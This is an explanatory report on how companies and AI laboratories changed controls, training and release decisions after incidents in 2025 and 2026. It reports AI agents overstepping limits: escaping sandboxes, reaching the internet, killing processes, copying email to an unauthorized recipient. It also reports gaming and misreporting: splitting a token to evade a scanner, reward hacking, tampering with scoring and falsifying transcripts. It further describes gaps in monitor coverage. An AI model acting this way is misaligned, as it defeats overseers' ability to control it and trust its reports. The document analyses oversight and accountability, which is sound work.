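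Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to production (its live systems), though The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. This approval step depends on a colleague reading the request, whereas correcting the role would not depend on anyone's attention. Both fixes would restrain a careless engineer as well as an agent, so they make sense under either account.

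### The cost of controls, and how to retire one

Peer review takes time from the people best able to do it, and reviewers can easily end up approving code without checking it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. An Amazon engineer told her that some people had stopped reviewing code. TechTarget cites another survey, by a company that sells a code-checking tool, in which only 48% of developers always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% did not fully trust it.

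Skipping the checks can cause bigger problems. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who let a coding agent change his website without waiting for his approval. The agent deleted years of course data, which he recovered with help from AWS.

Controls can also create pressure to evade them. At the retailer, slow approvals may already have contributed to the split refunds. Adding a second approver after the next incident might lengthen the wait and increase that pressure.

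Giving each control an end date can stop controls from piling up, because somebody then has to make a case for keeping it past that date. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, reported that the company then began a 90-day "code safety reset" with "temporary safety practices" for its most important retail systems. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said that only one of the incidents had involved such a tool. The denial may not conflict with NDTV's report, because the temporary practices seem to have applied to changes in important systems whether or not AI was involved.

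A control that never raises an alert may still be useful. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic checker that ran in a live agent system for 12 days and reported nothing, so its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, was undefined. The checker may have reported nothing partly because other improvements were preventing the failures it was meant to find.

The retailer can learn more by planting failures. Suppose it added a checking model after the incident to look for split refunds, and now wants to remove it. Staff send 200 planted splits through a test copy of the system with the checking model turned off. If the payment software holds all of them, the model adds little protection against splits. The retailer can then run the model for a month without letting it block anything, and review what it would have blocked. The model may catch something else, such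 as customers using stolen accounts.

The weekly refund check would not qualify for retirement under the same test, because it can catch refunds that never pass through the payment software. The retailer should require anyone who retires a control to record which failures it caught, what catches them now, and when someone will review the decision. The retailer should also keep using the regression tests for those failures after the control is retired.

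## How incidents changed training and release decisions at AI laboratories

Unlike the retailer, AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic can change a model's training, stop their own staff from using it, restrict access to its weights, or never release it.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The task, the grader and the software the model can use form a training environment. A faulty environment can teach a model to break rules. In one case from OpenAI's incident report, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used this access to change the time. The model received a positive reward in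 cases like this. Only the laboratory can fix the task that taught the behavior, although a company that deploys the finished model can block it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an early example, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By April 27, OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

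OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before launch, the update looked good in the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, which measured how a small number of users reacted to it. But some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh this vague doubt against two favorable sets of results, and it released the update.

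The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that OpenAI had used to help train the update. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block launches. Under the new rules, problems with deception, reliability or personality could stop a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test results were good. The company also began adding a test for flattery to its launch process. The rules leave a lot to judgment, because some tester will dislike almost any update.

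### A long-running model withdrawn from staff

In 2026, OpenAI let staff use a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, they told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the test's own instructions, which said to submit results to a public page on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer it ran on, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point.

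In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces that the scanner did not recognize and put them back together later. The refund agent got past its payment check in much the same way.

OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model. It turned the failures into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

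Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI gave no figures, and the model does not always attempt the same actions in a replay. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. The rating may be fair if the machine held only the model's own work, but OpenAI does not say whether it did.

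OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. It published this on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By then it was monitoring most internal use of its coding agents, but it acknowledges that the monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

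After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model most responsible for it. On August 7, the company also paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. The extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

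The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had also found early signs that Astra might have what it calls Critical hacking ability, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said the new measures were not solely a response to the breach. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. OpenAI might therefore have had to delay some of this work even without the attack.

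The incident report of August 26 contains a four-part plan covering security, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response. The security part removes most routes from research systems to the internet and puts several independent barriers in front of the rest. The incident response part includes a commitment to decide who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

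The most direct change to training concerns impossible tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks had written most of the messages on the message board. OpenAI is adding graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It also plans thresholds for intervening during a training run, to separate problems that need immediate containment from those that can wait until the next run. The plan does not define those thresholds.

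OpenAI had to stop work again on September 20, after a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

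OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on October 1, this time without giving the models live internet access. It reported that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The company announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

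In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central shutdown system. Before a model responds, the software that runs it must get approval from Control Room. If someone has stopped the model's research job, Control Room denies approval, and the model stops responding within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models it covers cannot respond until it is working again (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*).

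### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, gives Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards.

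Testers' doubts had not been enough to stop GPT-4o in 2025, but this time a fault in the model's behavior did stop a release, as the rules OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o would require. The evidence was probably stronger too, because it is easier to count how often a model exceeds its authority than to measure a feeling that something is off.

### Anthropic's faulty training environments

Anthropic began fixing its training before anyone knew about its models' intrusions into real organizations. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a measure of honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments, according to the company's *Improving our alignment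 and security efforts* (2026).

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning traces, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system and test the environments they had. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as tasks that invited cheating or did not work, and returned them to training only after fixing them. That percentage doesn't show how much of the training used the flagged environments.

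Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had released, did not misbehave as much.

This is good evidence that training in environments with many chances to cheat can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the April repairs worked, because Anthropic did not compare models trained before and after the repairs. A model that has just been trained on 80 bad environments may also behave very differently from one for which they were a small part of training.

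The spring work also missed the outside company's testing system where the intrusions happened. After finding the intrusions in July, Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a program that detects a model trying to escape. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending human review or a better version of the program.

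Outside hacking tests resumed under new rules, which apply to every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Run the test in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and check the configuration every time.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
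- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

The rule about wording comes from the July findings, because the false claim about internet access may have led Anthropic's models to question whether the systems they reached were real.

### Who decided, and who could check

| Case in 2026 | Trigger | Decision | Who decided | Stated condition for restart or release | Outside verification |
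|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | It got around its sandbox and a scanner | Withdraw it from staff | OpenAI, nobody named | New safeguards tested on past failures | None reported |
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Pause training for two weeks; hold the largest run | OpenAI, nobody named | Stronger security and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of good behavior | Two groups saw the earlier monitoring but did not check the fixes |
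| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Pause training and internal use for 11 days | OpenAI, nobody named | Fixes for the flaws its own tests found, and better monitoring and shutdown | One repair to public software |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | It strayed outside its authorized scope | Shelve the release | OpenAI, nobody named | Meeting its safety standards | Outsiders can see only that it is unreleased |
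| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments outpaced checks | Freeze changes for about a month | Anthropic, nobody named | Repair and recertification | None reported |
| Anthropic, outside tests | Intrusions during hacking tests | Halt the tests | Anthropic, nobody named | Testers commit to the new rules | Testers can check their own systems |
| Anthropic, riskier training | Same intrusions | Pause for several weeks | Anthropic, nobody named | Escape detection, and manual review for some | None reported by August 31 |

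The companies write that "we" paused or resumed, so a reader can't tell whether the people whose project was on hold took part in the decision. OpenAI does state in its incident report that its repairs went through its usual safety review, which involves a committee of the board and an internal group of safety leaders that advises management.

The public repair in the September row was made to Brotli, a common data compression tool. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in it, and Brotli's developers have since published a description of the flaw and a corrected version. Outsiders can inspect that repair, but most of the other repairs are inside OpenAI's own systems.

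METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to examine how it monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

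METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the rest. These findings describe the system as of July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it during the visit.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal does not cover companies that build products on those models, such as the retailer.

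On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that apply safety cases to reinforcement learning, where the safety argument would have to be made before a training run instead of just before a release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover internal use or release. By November 18, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to staff use and from there to the public.

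Suppose OpenAI wants to argue that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. The case might rest on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What past incidents add |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Attempts to break out of the sandbox | Routes that agents used in May, July and September, to try again |
| Staff would stop an agent that did | Drills with the alarm and shutdown systems | Actual response times |
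| The training does not reward escape attempts | Checks of each environment | Faulty tasks, to test whether the checks find them |

An incident record is especially useful to a reviewer trying to refute a safety case. If OpenAI had written a safety case before restarting its hacking tests on July 7, it would probably have argued that staff had closed the known routes out. The record from May and June showed agents finding one weakness after another in the same server, so a reviewer could have asked why they would not find another, as they did the day after the restart. The record only helps if the reviewer has seen it and understands it.

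The record can also show how long a response takes. In September, OpenAI's monitor flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Adding Control Room's 35 seconds brings the total to less than 19 minutes, plus however long the person takes to decide. In July, the agents needed more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox to Hugging Face's systems, so a response this fast could have stopped them. It might be too slow for a quicker attack, and a single incident can't establish how quickly staff would respond overnight.

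Accountability measures do not work if the records are false. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, which is a sensible precaution given that agents falsified some of their transcripts in July.

### Whether reviews made releases safer

Laboratories don't always act on the problems they discover. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, and the on-call staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

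When OpenAI did respond on July 5, it closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests within two days. In September, it waited 11 days and searched for unknown routes before restarting. The September approach was better, and the July failure is probably a large part of why OpenAI took it.

OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research systems, but the repairs did not contain the models. There was another escape in September, and the tests that followed still found ways out. Detection was much faster, taking 15 minutes in September compared with eight days for the July intrusion. The two events aren't closely comparable, because the July tests ran without a monitor like the one used in September. In a replay of the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, though with the benefit of hindsight.

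Models also continued to misbehave. The agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient did so a few weeks before November 18, so probably after the October restart.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of a better release decision, because OpenAI withheld the model from customers after it failed a test. It is less certain that earlier reviews caused that decision. OpenAI had just paused training for the second time in three months, and the public had recently learned that its agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI might have delayed the release under those circumstances even without a good review process.

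Customers also can't tell from the number of reported incidents whether releases are getting safer, because a company that searches its old records more thoroughly will find more incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same tests on each new model and publish how often it exceeds its authority, with outsiders keeping some of the tests secret. If the rate fell from one model to the next, and the tests resembled real work, customers would have a reason to believe that releases were getting safer.
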